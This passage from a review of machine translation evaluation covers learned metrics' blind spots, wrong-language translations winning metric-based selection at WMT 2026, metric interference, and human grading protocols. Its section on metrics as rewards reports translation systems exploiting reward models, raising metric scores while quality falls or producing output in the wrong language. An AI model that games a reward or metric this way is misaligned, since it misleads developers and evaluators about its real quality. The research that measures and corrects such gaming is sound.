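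| Gemini-3.5-Flash, comparing pairs | 0.224 | 20.2% | 0.306 | 36.0% |

Random guessing would find the best of the eight candidates 12.5% of the time. The largest CometKiwi had the highest Kendall correlation of any metric, at 0.052 for Chinese and 0.086 for Russian. If scores and quality were jointly normal, a Kendall correlation of 0.052 would correspond to a Pearson correlation of about 0.08, and picking the highest-scoring of eight candidates would raise quality by 0.12 standard deviations on average. Under the same assumption, Gemini's correlation of 0.224 would give a gain of 0.49 standard deviations.

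These figures may understate how well the metrics perform. Human grades are noisy, which lowers every correlation in the table, including Gemini's. The candidates also came from many systems, some of which developers had already tuned with learned metrics. A developer who reranks the outputs of a single untuned model has a different and possibly easier task. But Gemini was evaluated on the same candidates and against the same noisy grades, so neither problem fully explains its lead over the metrics. Wu and colleagues did not have Gemini score candidates one at a time, so its lead may come from being a larger and newer model as well as from seeing two candidates at once.

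### Russian instead of Kazakh

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for producing WMT 2026 reference translations. Ten of the sixteen language pairs had no human references, so the pipeline generated machine translations and selected the best as "pseudo-references". The selection step ran into a blind spot that nobody had deliberately planted.

Seven models translated 3,277 documents under up to five prompts, which made 26 combinations of model and prompt and 80,063 candidate translations. Two were GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other five were open-weight models, including Google's TranslateGemma and Tencent's HY-MT1.5, both built for translation. Three reference-free metrics scored the candidates: MetricX-24, CometKiwi-XL and xCOMET-XL. The first version of the selector ranked each document's candidates by MetricX and by CometKiwi, and kept the one with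 the best average rank.

A language identifier then flagged 154 of the 3,277 winners as in the wrong language. Nine of these were Indonesian that it had mistaken for Malay, which leaves 145. For Kazakh, 54 of 198 winners were in the wrong language, nearly all of them in Russian. For Belarusian it was 63 of 198, mostly in Ukrainian, and for Armenian 14. Kanojia and colleagues point out that these languages all have a neighbour with far more training data. Language family and script don't fully explain the errors, since Kazakh isn't related to Russian and Armenian doesn't use the Cyrillic alphabet.

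One source text was a short piece of film dialogue about a telephone call, with an instruction to translate it into Kazakh. A fluent Russian translation got the best score in the pool. It scored 1.65 on MetricX, where lower is better, while the Kazakh translation that eventually won scored 2.58. CometKiwi and xCOMET also ranked the Russian translation first, so no weighting of the three metrics would have rejected it.

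Kanojia and colleagues tried two remedies, but both fell short. First, they took the selector's top three candidates and chose the one that COMET scored as closest to the other two, a form of MBR decoding. This still left 87 documents flagged, because COMET can score several Russian candidates as close to one another. They also had GPT-5.5 edit the winning candidates, with a strict instruction about the target language. This left 19 documents flagged, 18 of them Indonesian false alarms, but GPT-5.5 rewrote more than 98% of the documents to fix a problem in fewer than 5%.

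The remedy they adopted was a penalty in the selection itself. For each candidate c, the selector computes

F(c) = z(c) − λ · p(c)

Here z(c) is the MetricX score in standard deviations above the average for that document's candidates, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The penalty applies only if the identifier classifies c as being in the wrong language, and p(c) is the identifier's confidence. With λ = 3, the Russian film dialogue's score dropped from 0.82 to −2.18, and the Kazakh version won with 0.71. Across all documents, the identifier flagged 162 winners without the penalty, 12 with λ = 1, and none with λ = 3.

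Kanojia and colleagues stress that the new selector has a better average MetricX score than the first, 4.005 against 4.068. But the new selector chose almost entirely by MetricX, while the first also used CometKiwi, so a better MetricX score is unsurprising. The more useful comparison is with the same selector without the penalty. Its score was 0.05 better, so replacing 162 flagged documents made the average slightly worse.

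### What people thought of the selections

Before using MetricX alone, Kanojia and colleagues checked MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi against the human grades from WMT 2025. The metrics agreed with people about which of two translations was better in only 56% to 58% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. For each of 1,409 paragraphs, they then took the translation that people had graded highest and compared its grade with its score from each metric. The correlation was 0.495 for MetricX, 0.166 for xCOMET and 0.071 for CometKiwi.

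The first of these figures may overstate MetricX's performance. The paragraphs cover seven language pairs, and the two with the lowest human grades, English–Estonian and English–Icelandic, also had the worst MetricX scores. Part of the correlation could therefore come from differences between languages, which don't help in choosing among candidate translations of one source. Kanojia and colleagues also combined the three metrics and tested the combination on language pairs they had not used to set the weights. Its correlation was 0.370, against 0.346 for MetricX alone, a difference they judged too small to matter.

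WMT's annotators later graded the pseudo-references as if they were an entry in the translation competition. The scores depended heavily on which model's translation the selector had kept. Those from GPT-5.5 or Gemini averaged 81.4 out of 100, only 1.4 points below Gemini's own entry on the same segments. Those from open-weight models averaged 65.2, 17.3 points below Gemini, and the gap grew to 25.5 points on spoken documents. Gemini's own entry scored nearly the same in both groups, so the texts in the second group were no harder to translate.

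Unsurprisingly, translations by GPT-5.5 and Gemini came close to those models' own entries. The large loss in the second group is more informative, because the pool for most of these documents also contained candidates from GPT-5.5 and Gemini. The table compares human grades for the selected translations with the average MetricX score of all the translations each model produced for the graded documents.

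| Model | Selected documents with human grades | Average human grade | Average MetricX score, all candidates (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TranslateGemma | 564 | 54.1 | 4.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 578 | 79.0 | 5.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 506 | 80.9 | 5.11 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 377 | 52.8 | 5.40 |
| Tower-Plus | 122 | 63.9 | 9.51 |
| Aya-Expanse | 89 | 67.1 | 12.53 |
| EuroLLM | 35 | 62.6 | 13.03 |

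MetricX ranked TranslateGemma first of the seven models, but people gave its selected translations the second-lowest grade. The rank correlation between the MetricX and human results is only 0.07. People graded each model only on the documents where its translation was selected, so their grades don't rank the models fairly. But the grades do show the quality of the translations the hospital would get if it used the selector.

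This failure is partly due to information the metrics lacked. Annotators judged spoken documents against the original video, while the metrics worked line by line from automatic transcripts. The human grades also reflected whether a translation followed WMT's instructions, which were part of the task. TranslateGemma and HY-MT ran under their own fixed prompts, which left out those instructions, and the metrics could not detect the omission. Missing instructions don't explain the whole failure, though, because Tower-Plus, Aya-Expanse and EuroLLM received them and their selected translations still scored far below those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

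The pseudo-references did their intended job much better than these grades suggest. For the segments that also had a human translation from scratch, Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by chrF, once against the pseudo-references and once against the human ones. The two rankings agreed with the human ranking about equally well, with Kendall correlations of 0.83 and 0.82. Systems can still be ranked roughly correctly with faulty references, at least by a character-overlap metric. Nobody has yet tested the pseudo-references with a learned metric, or for the ten language pairs without human references.

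### Metrics as labels and rewards

TranslateGemma's high MetricX scores have another possible cause. Google trained the model by reinforcement learning with several reward models, including a reference-free version of MetricX (Finkelstein, Caswell and colleagues, *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, 2026). This training can be expected to raise the model's MetricX scores. Kanojia and colleagues' data can't separate this effect from that of the missing instructions. Testing for it would require a version of TranslateGemma trained without MetricX.

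Reinforcement learning has the same weakness as selection, but can take it further. Developers usually limit how far training may move a system from its original behaviour. A common formula maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of the distance from the original system, and the ideal result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(M(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the original probability of translation y, π(y) is its new probability, and M(y) is the metric's score. The smaller β is, the more strongly training favours high-scoring translations. Under the same assumptions as before, the average score rises by 1/β and the average quality by r/β. With β = 0.5 and r = 0.3, that is 2 standard deviations against 0.6. Selection from ten candidates stops at 1.54, because it can only choose from what the system happened to produce. Training can keep going and eventually reach outputs that the original system would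 almost never generate, as with the German hotel review that Yan and colleagues got by training on BLEURT.

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He et al., 2024) used a reference-free metric as the reward and found that the reward rose while translation quality fell. The paper attributed this to wrong translations that the metric scored highly. To fix it, He and colleagues detected such translations with simple rules and subtracted a penalty from the reward, similar to the language penalty in selection. Kanojia and colleagues cite *Mending the Holes* (Yifeng Liu et al., 2026), which found that translation systems in multilingual training can also exploit their reward models by producing output in the wrong language.

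A metric can also shape training without serving as a reward, by labelling pairs of translations. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), each training example has a preferred translation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and training lowers the loss

L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the system makes y⁺ more likely, and y⁻ less likely, than they originally were. People can supply the labels, but a metric is cheaper. If the metric prefers the hospital letter with "Tuesday" to the clumsy one with "Thursday", the system learns to prefer it as well, and the metric's mistake becomes the system's.

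Optimising for a metric can still improve translations overall. Direct Quality Optimization, described in a paper in the 2025 conference proceedings edited by Haddow and colleagues, is a variant of DPO that uses labels from a reference-free metric. It improved results in all the languages of a multilingual system, including those left out of this stage of training, and human evaluation confirmed the improvement. Learning the metric's quirks for particular sentences would not easily explain the gains in the languages left out, although the system could have learned quirks that apply to every language.

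The metric may influence a system even before training, through the choice of data. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers recommended collections of translations for training and supplied CometKiwi scores for most of them. Anyone who filtered the data by those scores let CometKiwi influence which translations their system learned from.

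### Metric interference

Pombal and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call this problem metric interference. It occurs when developers use a metric to build a system and someone then evaluates the system with the same metric or a related one. They studied it in data filtering and decoding, and found that it strongly distorted the scores of individual translations, even when the evaluation used a different metric from the one used to build the system.

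The calculation for selection shows why switching metrics doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a developer picks the best of ten candidates with one metric, and an evaluator scores the winners with another. If the two metrics correlate at ρ, the second metric's score rises by ρ × 1.54 standard deviations. With ρ = 0.6, it rises by 0.92. If the first metric's correlation with quality is 0.3, quality rises by only 0.46, half as much. The evaluator can estimate the gain in quality accurately only if the two metrics have nothing in common beyond what each needs to track quality. Learned metrics tend to share much more than that, because they often build on similar language models and train on many of the same human grades, including any oversights in them.

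In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) compared the metric scores of MBR-decoded translations with human grades. Learned metrics overrated these translations, whether they had been selected with the same metric or a different learned one. To reduce this bias, the researchers selected translations with several metrics together, and human graders preferred the results to those selected with a single metric. However, this leaves the evaluator with fewer independent metrics for scoring the translations.

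Pombal and colleagues worked on the evaluation instead, with a method called MintAdjust that corrects the scores for interference. On WMT's 2024 test set, it ranked translations and systems more accurately than the leading metrics for most language pairs, and the improvement was clearest for strong systems. It also did better than the combination of metrics that WMT's organisers used that year.

The pseudo-references that WMT (2026) supplies to metrics add a less visible form of interference. If MetricX selects the references, a system that produces the kind of translation MetricX scores highly could have an advantage under any metric that uses those references, even chrF. Kanojia and colleagues recorded which model supplied each pseudo-reference, so that later users can leave out a suspicious model. They also found a likely case in their own results. GPT-5.5, which had supplied 23% of the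 pseudo-references, got the highest chrF score against them but came only eighth in the human grading.

### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

The human evaluations at WMT provide a check on metric-tuned systems. In 2025 the organisers published an automatic ranking before the human evaluation results. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that this ranking might favour systems that rerank candidates with a metric or use MBR decoding.

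For most language pairs, the ranking combined CometKiwi-XL, xCOMET-XL, MetricX-24 and two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A. The language models graded translations without a reference, using a prompt called GEMBA-ESA. To put the five on a common scale, the organisers took each system's average score x under each one and computed

z = (x − median) / (highest score − 25th percentile)

They then averaged the five results with equal weight, so the three learned metrics made up three-fifths of the total. The language models were supposed to offset the bias towards reranked output, but some participants had used GEMBA-ESA as a reward too.

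Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters from Tencent, came first in every language pair but one. Its scores for English–Egyptian Arabic show how:

| System | Automatic rank | CometKiwi-XL | xCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 (lower is better) | Grade by GPT-4.1 | Grade by Command A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 0.658 | 0.388 | 5.7 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Yolu | 7 | 0.658 | 0.323 | 6.6 | 63.9 | 67.8 |
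| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 0.552 | 0.267 | 7.6 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 0.534 | 0.265 | 7.8 | 84.1 | 78.4 |

All three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT far above Gemini, but both language models put Gemini ahead. The disagreement was sharper for Yolu, which tied for the best CometKiwi score but got poor grades from both language models. GPT-4.1 may favour its own translations, but that wouldn't explain Gemini's lead over Shy-hunyuan-MT.

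Human graders then overturned the automatic result. Kocmi and colleagues report in the findings that Shy-hunyuan-MT performed considerably below the top systems, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best overall, winning in 14 language pairs. They conclude that the automatic scores were biased. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the strongest of the systems that used only public data and models and had at most 20 billion parameters, with a place in the winning group for ten language pairs. This roughly matches the calculation for selection, which predicts that when the metric has no large blind spot, the system can be good but not nearly as good as its scores.

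Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri, where it came 21st of 35. For that pair, the organisers used only chrF++ because they did not trust the learned metrics for such a low-resource language. The low rank could mean that the system's lead elsewhere depended on learned metrics, or only that the system was poor at Bhojpuri.

For 2026, WMT planned to have people grade all the submitted systems except obvious outliers, instead of using automatic scores to drop the weaker ones. Kanojia and colleagues analysed human grades for 44 systems in sixteen language pairs. Human translations from scratch came first. Post-edited human translations came eighth when every segment counted equally, and second when every document did. These averages are only a rough guide, because annotators graded different systems on different sets of segments.

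An automatic evaluator, FACET, had ranked the translations very differently. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), post-edited translations had the best average rank of any system, 1.3, while translations from scratch were mid-table at 13.3. The paper had no human grades, so it left open whether this ranking reflected more polished work. The human grades now available suggest that FACET badly underrated the translations from scratch. One possible reason is that post-edited translations start as machine output and keep much of its wording, which automatic evaluators tend to score well.

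Early figures for 2026 also show how well different metrics matched the human grades. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces them from WMT's findings for eight language pairs. The table's middle column gives the correlation between metrics and people on the differences between translations shown on the same screen. The last column gives their agreement on which of two systems is better, adjusted for how certain each difference is.

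| Evaluator | Differences between translations | Agreement on systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash, no reference | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi-22, no reference | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The simple character matching of chrF ranked systems better than all three COMET models did. That would make sense if many developers had tuned their systems with learned metrics and hardly any with chrF. But the 2026 task also included instructions and video that the COMET models never received, and chrF may have benefited from references that resembled the output of the strongest systems. CometKiwi was at a further disadvantage because it had no reference.

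Tencent's team now relies mainly on language models that check each translation against a list of error types because, it says, learned metrics struggle to tell strong systems apart. The team uses these scores both to guide development and to report Hy-MT3's quality, so interference could recur with a different kind of judge.

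## How metric output affects human evaluation, 2024 to 2026

Human grading showed in 2025 that Shy-hunyuan-MT's metric scores were inflated. Human grades can reveal such inflation only if they are reasonably independent of the metrics. Researchers have tried showing annotators errors that a model has already marked, and highlighting doubtful words for translators who correct machine output. WMT has also used automatic scores to decide which systems people grade.

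### Errors marked in advance

ESA annotators spend much of their time looking for errors. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) used GPT-4 to mark errors first, with the GEMBA-MQM prompt. Annotators saw these marks in the translation and could delete, change or add to them before choosing the score themselves. The prompt tends to produce too many marks, which is better than too few because deleting a false mark takes less time than finding a missed error.

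The 21 annotators, all professional translators, graded thirteen sets of English–German translations from WMT 2023, each with 207 segments. One set was translated by humans. The set-up followed *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ESA and compared it with DA and MQM.

| | ESA | ESA with GPT-4's marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
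| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Agreement between annotators' scores (Spearman) | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Damaged translation: annotator marked the damage | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged translation: score lower than for the original | 86% | 76% |

The annotators' time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but their time per segment fell by only about 10%. They ended up with more than three times as many marks as before, most of them from GPT-4.

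The annotators deleted GPT-4's error mark in 28% of the segments where it had marked exactly one error, and added at least one error in 12% of the segments where it had marked none. They edited as much at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they didn't gradually stop checking.

The last two rows of the table come from a test for over-reliance. For every 100 segments, the researchers added twelve translations with damage that GPT-4's marks did not cover. In one, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". Annotators with GPT-4's marks were better at marking the damage but less likely to give the damaged version a lower score. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that over-reliance was low, but their evidence is mixed because ESA ranks systems by the scores, and GPT-4's marks made annotators worse at scoring. After seeing damage that GPT-4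 had missed, annotators trusted it a little less, accepting 73% of its marks in the next document, down from 84% in the one before.

Annotators can easily spot nonsense about squirrels without help. An unmarked "Tuesday" in the hospital letter would be harder to catch, since an annotator who trusts the marks has little reason to check the weekday against the source. The experiment didn't separately test plausible errors like this one, so the harm most relevant to blind spots remains unconfirmed.

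The higher agreement between annotators is also ambiguous, because people who start from the same marks will agree more often even where the marks are wrong. Some of the improvement was probably real, since the assisted scores also matched WMT's separate MQM grades slightly better than ordinary ESA scores did (Kendall correlations of 0.29 and 0.24). Zouhar and colleagues estimate that 2,000 assisted grades rank systems as reliably as 2,500 ordinary ones. They measured how often a small sample gives the same ranking as the full set of grades from the same protocol. That consistency indicates accuracy only if errors in the grades don't favour particular systems, and GPT-4's marks might favour some.

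Both GEMBA and the assisted annotators ranked GPT-4's own translations first. GPT-4 may have been the best system, but Zouhar and colleagues treat the result as a sign of bias and suggest using two different language models to supply the marks. They also warn against using assisted grades to test metrics. If annotators leave most of GEMBA's marks in place, GEMBA will agree with their grades partly because those grades include its own marks.

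Skipping the segments in which GPT-4 found no errors would save almost a quarter of the work, and all but one pair of systems would stay in the same order. But annotators had found errors in 12% of those segments, or about 3% of all segments. Skipping them hardly matters for ranking systems, but it would remove the segments that show which errors GPT-4 misses.

### Highlights for post-editors

Metrics can also influence people who correct translations. WMT encouraged post-editing for its 2026 references, so anything that influences post-editors may also affect the text that metrics compare translations with. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of highlighting probable errors on the editing screen.

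They recruited 42 professionals for English–Italian and English–Dutch. Twenty-four did the main editing, on social media posts and biomedical abstracts that an open translation model had translated. Each worked under one of four conditions, with three translators per condition and language:

- no highlights
- highlights from xCOMET
- highlights where the translation model itself was uncertain, measured by how much its word probabilities varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off
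- highlights on words that at least two of three other professionals had changed, as a best case

The researchers used a trial task to spread fast and slow translators evenly over the conditions. Afterwards, every translator edited a few more documents without highlights, and twelve others helped grade the results.

No kind of highlight made editing consistently faster. Two-thirds of the translators who used highlights edited biomedical texts more slowly than they had without them, some taking twice as long. The same share edited social media posts faster, up to three times faster in some cases. Sarti and colleagues suspect that highlights in medical texts led translators to check terminology, while the style problems in posts were quick to fix. Differences between individual translators mattered more than the type of highlight.

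The effect of highlights on the amount of editing depended on the language. Italian translators changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them. Dutch translators changed 14% without them and 9% to 11% with them. Sarti and colleagues suggest cultural differences as an explanation, but the figures without highlights come from three translators per language. Much of the contrast could arise because those three Italians happened to edit unusually little and the three Dutch translators unusually heavily.

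To find out whether highlights pointed to real problems or just attracted edits, the researchers laid each set of highlights over the work of translators who had not seen any. They then computed

Λ = P(edit | highlighted) / P(edit | not highlighted)

A Λ of 2 means that translators were twice as likely to edit highlighted text as other text. For Dutch, xCOMET's highlights had a Λ of 3.43 among translators who saw them and 2.33 among those who didn't. Seeing the highlights therefore seems to have drawn edits towards them, but they also marked many words that translators would have changed anyway. For Italian, Λ was lower among translators who saw the highlights (2.00, compared with 3.50), because they edited much more text overall, including text outside the highlights.

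Post-editing improved the translations in every condition, and average grades differed only slightly between conditions. Highlights helped most clearly with 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as reversed numbers and missing negations. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than translators without. Each condition had only 39 chances per language to correct a planted error, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

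Most translators didn't notice this benefit. They said the highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors, and several called the highlights distracting. Even the best-case highlights got little praise, so more accurate metrics might not solve the problem.

The study shows that highlights can change where and how much people edit, and that they can waste time on some texts. It doesn't show that they make the final translation worse. Results for the planted errors suggest that highlights improve it, at least for errors that get highlighted, and the highlights covered most of the planted errors. The published averages don't show whether translators with highlights miss more of the unmarked errors.

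xCOMET itself was a poor judge of the editing. It registered no improvement in the biomedical texts, although the human graders saw a large one.

### Letting metrics choose the systems

Annotators see the translations that a metric has marked, but they never see translations from systems that organisers excluded from human evaluation because of their automatic scores.

In 2025, WMT had 60 systems and couldn't afford to have people grade them all, so it used an automatic ranking to choose which ones people would grade. For each language pair, Kocmi and colleagues first took the eight highest-ranked constrained systems (small ones built from public data and models). They then added the highest-ranked of the remaining systems until they had 18, or sometimes more. For the systems left out, the automatic rank became the official result. Another 15 language pairs had no human evaluation.

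For English–Egyptian Arabic, Cohere's Command A narrowly took the last human evaluation slot available on overall score. It was 15th of 37 in the automatic ranking with a combined score of 8.3, where lower is better, and the next system, AyaExpanse-32B, missed out with 8.4. All three learned metrics gave AyaExpanse the better score. Command A got in because of the scores from the two language models used as graders, one of which was Command A itself.

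Kocmi and colleagues report in the findings that the human graders then ranked Command A third. With a slightly different mix of metrics, one of the best systems for this language pair could have ended up with a poor automatic rank as its official result. Something like this may have happened to other systems, but nobody can tell from the 2025 data because the systems that missed the cut have no human grades. The harm from the ranking's bias is therefore well documented for systems that people graded, but the loss of a good system is plausible and unconfirmed.

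Automatic predictions also affected which texts people saw. For news, speech and social media, the organisers used a model to predict translation quality from the source alone, and kept the documents with the lowest predictions. This made the test harder, as intended. But if the model wrongly predicts good translations for some type of difficult text, the test will contain little of it. The organisers checked the chosen documents for garbled text, which wouldn't reveal such a gap.

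WMT (2026) dropped the automatic filter and the preliminary ranking. The announcement doesn't explain why, but the bias found in 2025 is a likely reason. If far too many teams entered, WMT could still remove the worst unconstrained systems. It planned to save money through dynamic sampling, used alongside contrastive ESA.

*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do such sampling without a metric. People first grade every system on a few texts. Each system's chance of getting the next grade is then proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With four systems, the leader gets 48% of the new grades and the others get 24%, 16% and 12%. Because every system keeps some chance of further grades, a good system that got low grades at first by chance can still move up. In simulations on translation data, this method ranked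 the top systems better than spreading the same number of grades evenly.

### Correcting a biased metric with human grades

A biased metric can still save human work if people grade a random sample and the evaluator uses those grades to estimate the metric's error. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, call this prediction-powered evaluation. To compare two systems, one takes L segments with human grades and U segments without, and computes

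δ = λ · (average of F₁ − F₂ over the U ungraded segments) + average of [(Y₁ − Y₂) − λ · (F₁ − F₂)] over the L graded segments

Here Y₁ and Y₂ are the human grades for the two systems' translations of a segment, F₁ and F₂ are the metric's scores for those translations, and λ sets the metric's weight. With λ = 0, the formula uses only the human grades.

Suppose system 1 has been tuned to the metric. On 1,000 ungraded segments, the metric puts it 6 points ahead of system 2. On 100 graded segments, the metric puts it 7 points ahead, but people put it 1 point behind. With λ = 1, the estimate is

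6 + (−1 − 7) = −2

so system 2 is better, even though the metric alone would have declared system 1 the clear winner. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 3 + (−1 − 3.5) = −1.5.

The result is lower than the −1 from the human grades alone because the metric's lead for system 1 was larger in the graded sample than elsewhere. If the metric follows quality at all, the sample probably contained slightly too many segments that suit system 1, and the formula corrects for that. A constant bias in the metric, such as 8 extra points for every translation by system 1, appears in both averages and cancels out. The estimate is correct on average for any fixed λ, as long as the graded segments are a random sample of the same material.

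How much work this saves depends on r, the correlation between the human and metric differences from segment to segment. With the best choice of λ, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of Y₁ − Y₂) / L · (1 − r² · U / (L + U))

If there are many more ungraded than graded segments, the metric reduces the number of human grades needed by a share of about r², where r is the correlation between metric scores and human grades. A correlation of 0.6 saves 36% of the grades, but one of 0.3 saves only 9%. Even a metric that tends to score worse translations higher would help, because r² is positive even when r is negative.

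Gao and colleagues tested the method on six datasets from WMT 2022 to 2024. They treated the difference in human grades over a whole dataset as the true difference, then repeatedly drew 20 to 200 graded segments and 800 ungraded ones. For each draw, they computed a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true difference in 95% of draws. With GEMBA's scores alone, the intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The combined method's intervals contained it nearly 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human grades alone. Using MetricX in the combined method narrowed the intervals much more than using BLEU.

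In simulations with very small samples, the standard significance test too often found differences that weren't there, because it had to estimate the variances and λ from few grades. A permutation test, which randomly swaps the two systems' results to measure how large a gap chance can produce, was more reliable. It also helps to grade both systems on the same segments, since using different ones raised the variance of the combined estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

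The method requires some human grades for every system, so it couldn't have helped the systems that missed WMT's cut in 2025. It fits better with the 2026 plan to have people grade all systems, because it could reduce the number of grades each one needs.

The formula also corrects the metric only towards what graders report. If most graders overlook "Tuesday" in the hospital letter, the corrected estimate will contain the same oversight, however many segments the metric scores. If the graders start from the metric's marks, their grades may share its errors, and the formula can't remove shared errors.

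## Whether side-by-side grading catches what single grading misses, 2025 to 2026

If most graders overlook the "Tuesday" error in candidate A, more grades of the same kind won't reveal it, but showing graders candidate B on the same screen might. Researchers have been testing side-by-side grading with professional translators since 2025.

The case for side-by-side grading combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that graders who see only one translation miss errors. The second is that they treat the same error inconsistently, such as by marking a mistaken "Tuesday" in one translation and overlooking it in the next. The third is that they can't tell that a better translation exists, even if they grade the one they see fairly. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, graders could be perfectly consistent and still miss errors, if they overlooked the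 same ones every time.

### The same error in two translations

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, compared three protocols on news texts from WMT 2023. In pointwise MQM, graders marked errors in one translation at a time. In the second protocol, they marked errors in two translations of the same text, shown side by side. In the third, they marked no errors and only judged whether one of the two translations was better or much better, or whether they were about the same.

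For each document, the same three professional translators graded all the translations under every protocol. The study covered Chinese–English and English–German, with five pairs of systems for each. The researchers chose pairs that xCOMET could not distinguish, because close cases are the hardest to grade. One Chinese–English annotator marked far more errors than the others, so the researchers excluded the segments that person had graded, which left 220 Chinese–English segments and 104 English–German ones.

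| | Pointwise MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Side-by-side ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between annotators (α), Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement between annotators (α), English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Shared errors marked consistently, systems paired in the study, Chinese–English | 26.8% | 67.5% | – |
| Shared errors marked consistently, systems paired in the study, English–German | 45.1% | 78.7% | – |
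| Shared errors marked consistently, other systems, Chinese–English | 26.8% | 46.9% | – |
| Shared errors marked consistently, other systems, English–German | 45.6% | 63.5% | – |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

The biggest change with side-by-side grading is that annotators are more consistent. When two translations contained the same error, annotators grading one translation at a time marked the same words in both less than half the time. With the translations side by side, they did so more than two-thirds of the time, and they nearly always gave the error the same category and severity in both. Each comparison uses marks from the same person, so differences in strictness between annotators can't explain the change.

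Ordinary lapses of attention are enough to produce low consistency. Suppose an annotator notices a certain kind of error 60% of the time, independently in each translation. She marks it in both translations with probability 0.36, in exactly one with probability 0.48, and in neither with probability 0.16. Of the errors she marks at least once, she marks

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.48) = 43%

in both. A measure that starts from the annotators' own marks has no record of the other 16%, which she misses twice.

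Part of the improvement probably came from practice and familiarity, because annotators did the pointwise marking in 2023 for another project and then marked the same translations side by side in 2024. The "other systems" in the table help separate this from the effect of the shared screen, because annotators never saw those translations next to each other. Consistency for those systems still rose by 20 points for Chinese–English and 18 for English–German, compared with 41 and 34 points for the systems that shared a screen. The differences of 21 and 16 points are a cautious estimate of the shared screen's effect. The true effect may be larger, since Song and colleagues think that working with pairs also sharpened the annotators' standards for translations they saw on separate screens.

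Inconsistent marking also creates false differences between translations. If two translations both wrongly say "Tuesday" and the annotator marks only one of them, the other looks better by a full major error. Pointwise MQM produced the fewest ties, which fits this explanation.

The gains in agreement between annotators are less impressive. Krippendorff's α is defined as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement actually observed and D_e is what chance would produce. As with κ, 0 means chance level and 1 means complete agreement. Here the annotators had to agree on whether the first translation was better, the second was better, or the two were equal. Only side-by-side MQM for English–German moved far from the pointwise figure, and even 0.359 is low. The paper's own section on limitations says that neither side-by-side protocol significantly raised agreement among these experts, though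 it might do so for crowd workers.

Comparing translations without marking errors helped least. Song and colleagues suggest that annotators who only rank must weigh accuracy and style in their heads, which leaves more room for personal taste. However, they estimate that ranking costs about a third less than MQM. Agreement was highest on the shortest segments.

### Whether graders find more errors

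Consistency can rise in two ways, and only the first helps with missed errors. An annotator who has marked a mistake in one translation may then find it in the other and mark it there too. Or she may see the same phrase in both, decide that it's acceptable after all, and remove the mark.

Song and colleagues report signs that side-by-side grading catches errors that single grading misses. In Chinese–English, annotators marked more major accuracy errors side by side than they had when grading one translation at a time. They had already marked some of these errors in the earlier round, but as terminology or style errors. To examine the rest, the researchers reviewed 50 random segments from ONLINE-A, the system whose accuracy errors had increased most. Annotators had not marked many of those errors at all in the earlier round.

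This is weak evidence for a general effect. The paper doesn't give a number for "many", and newly marked errors are most likely to appear in the output of the system with the largest increase. Rechecking the same translation a year later could also reveal missed errors, even without a competing translation beside it. In English–German, the mix of error types hardly changed.

In *Contrastive ESA*, published in July 2026, Zouhar and colleagues varied the number of translations on the screen within one campaign. Contrastive ESA shows a source document with its translations in columns. Annotators mark errors and score segments as in ESA, but the scores go up in steps of 5 and come with written descriptions. For instance, a score of 85 or more means the text needs little or no proofreading. Annotators can also return to earlier screens and change their grades.

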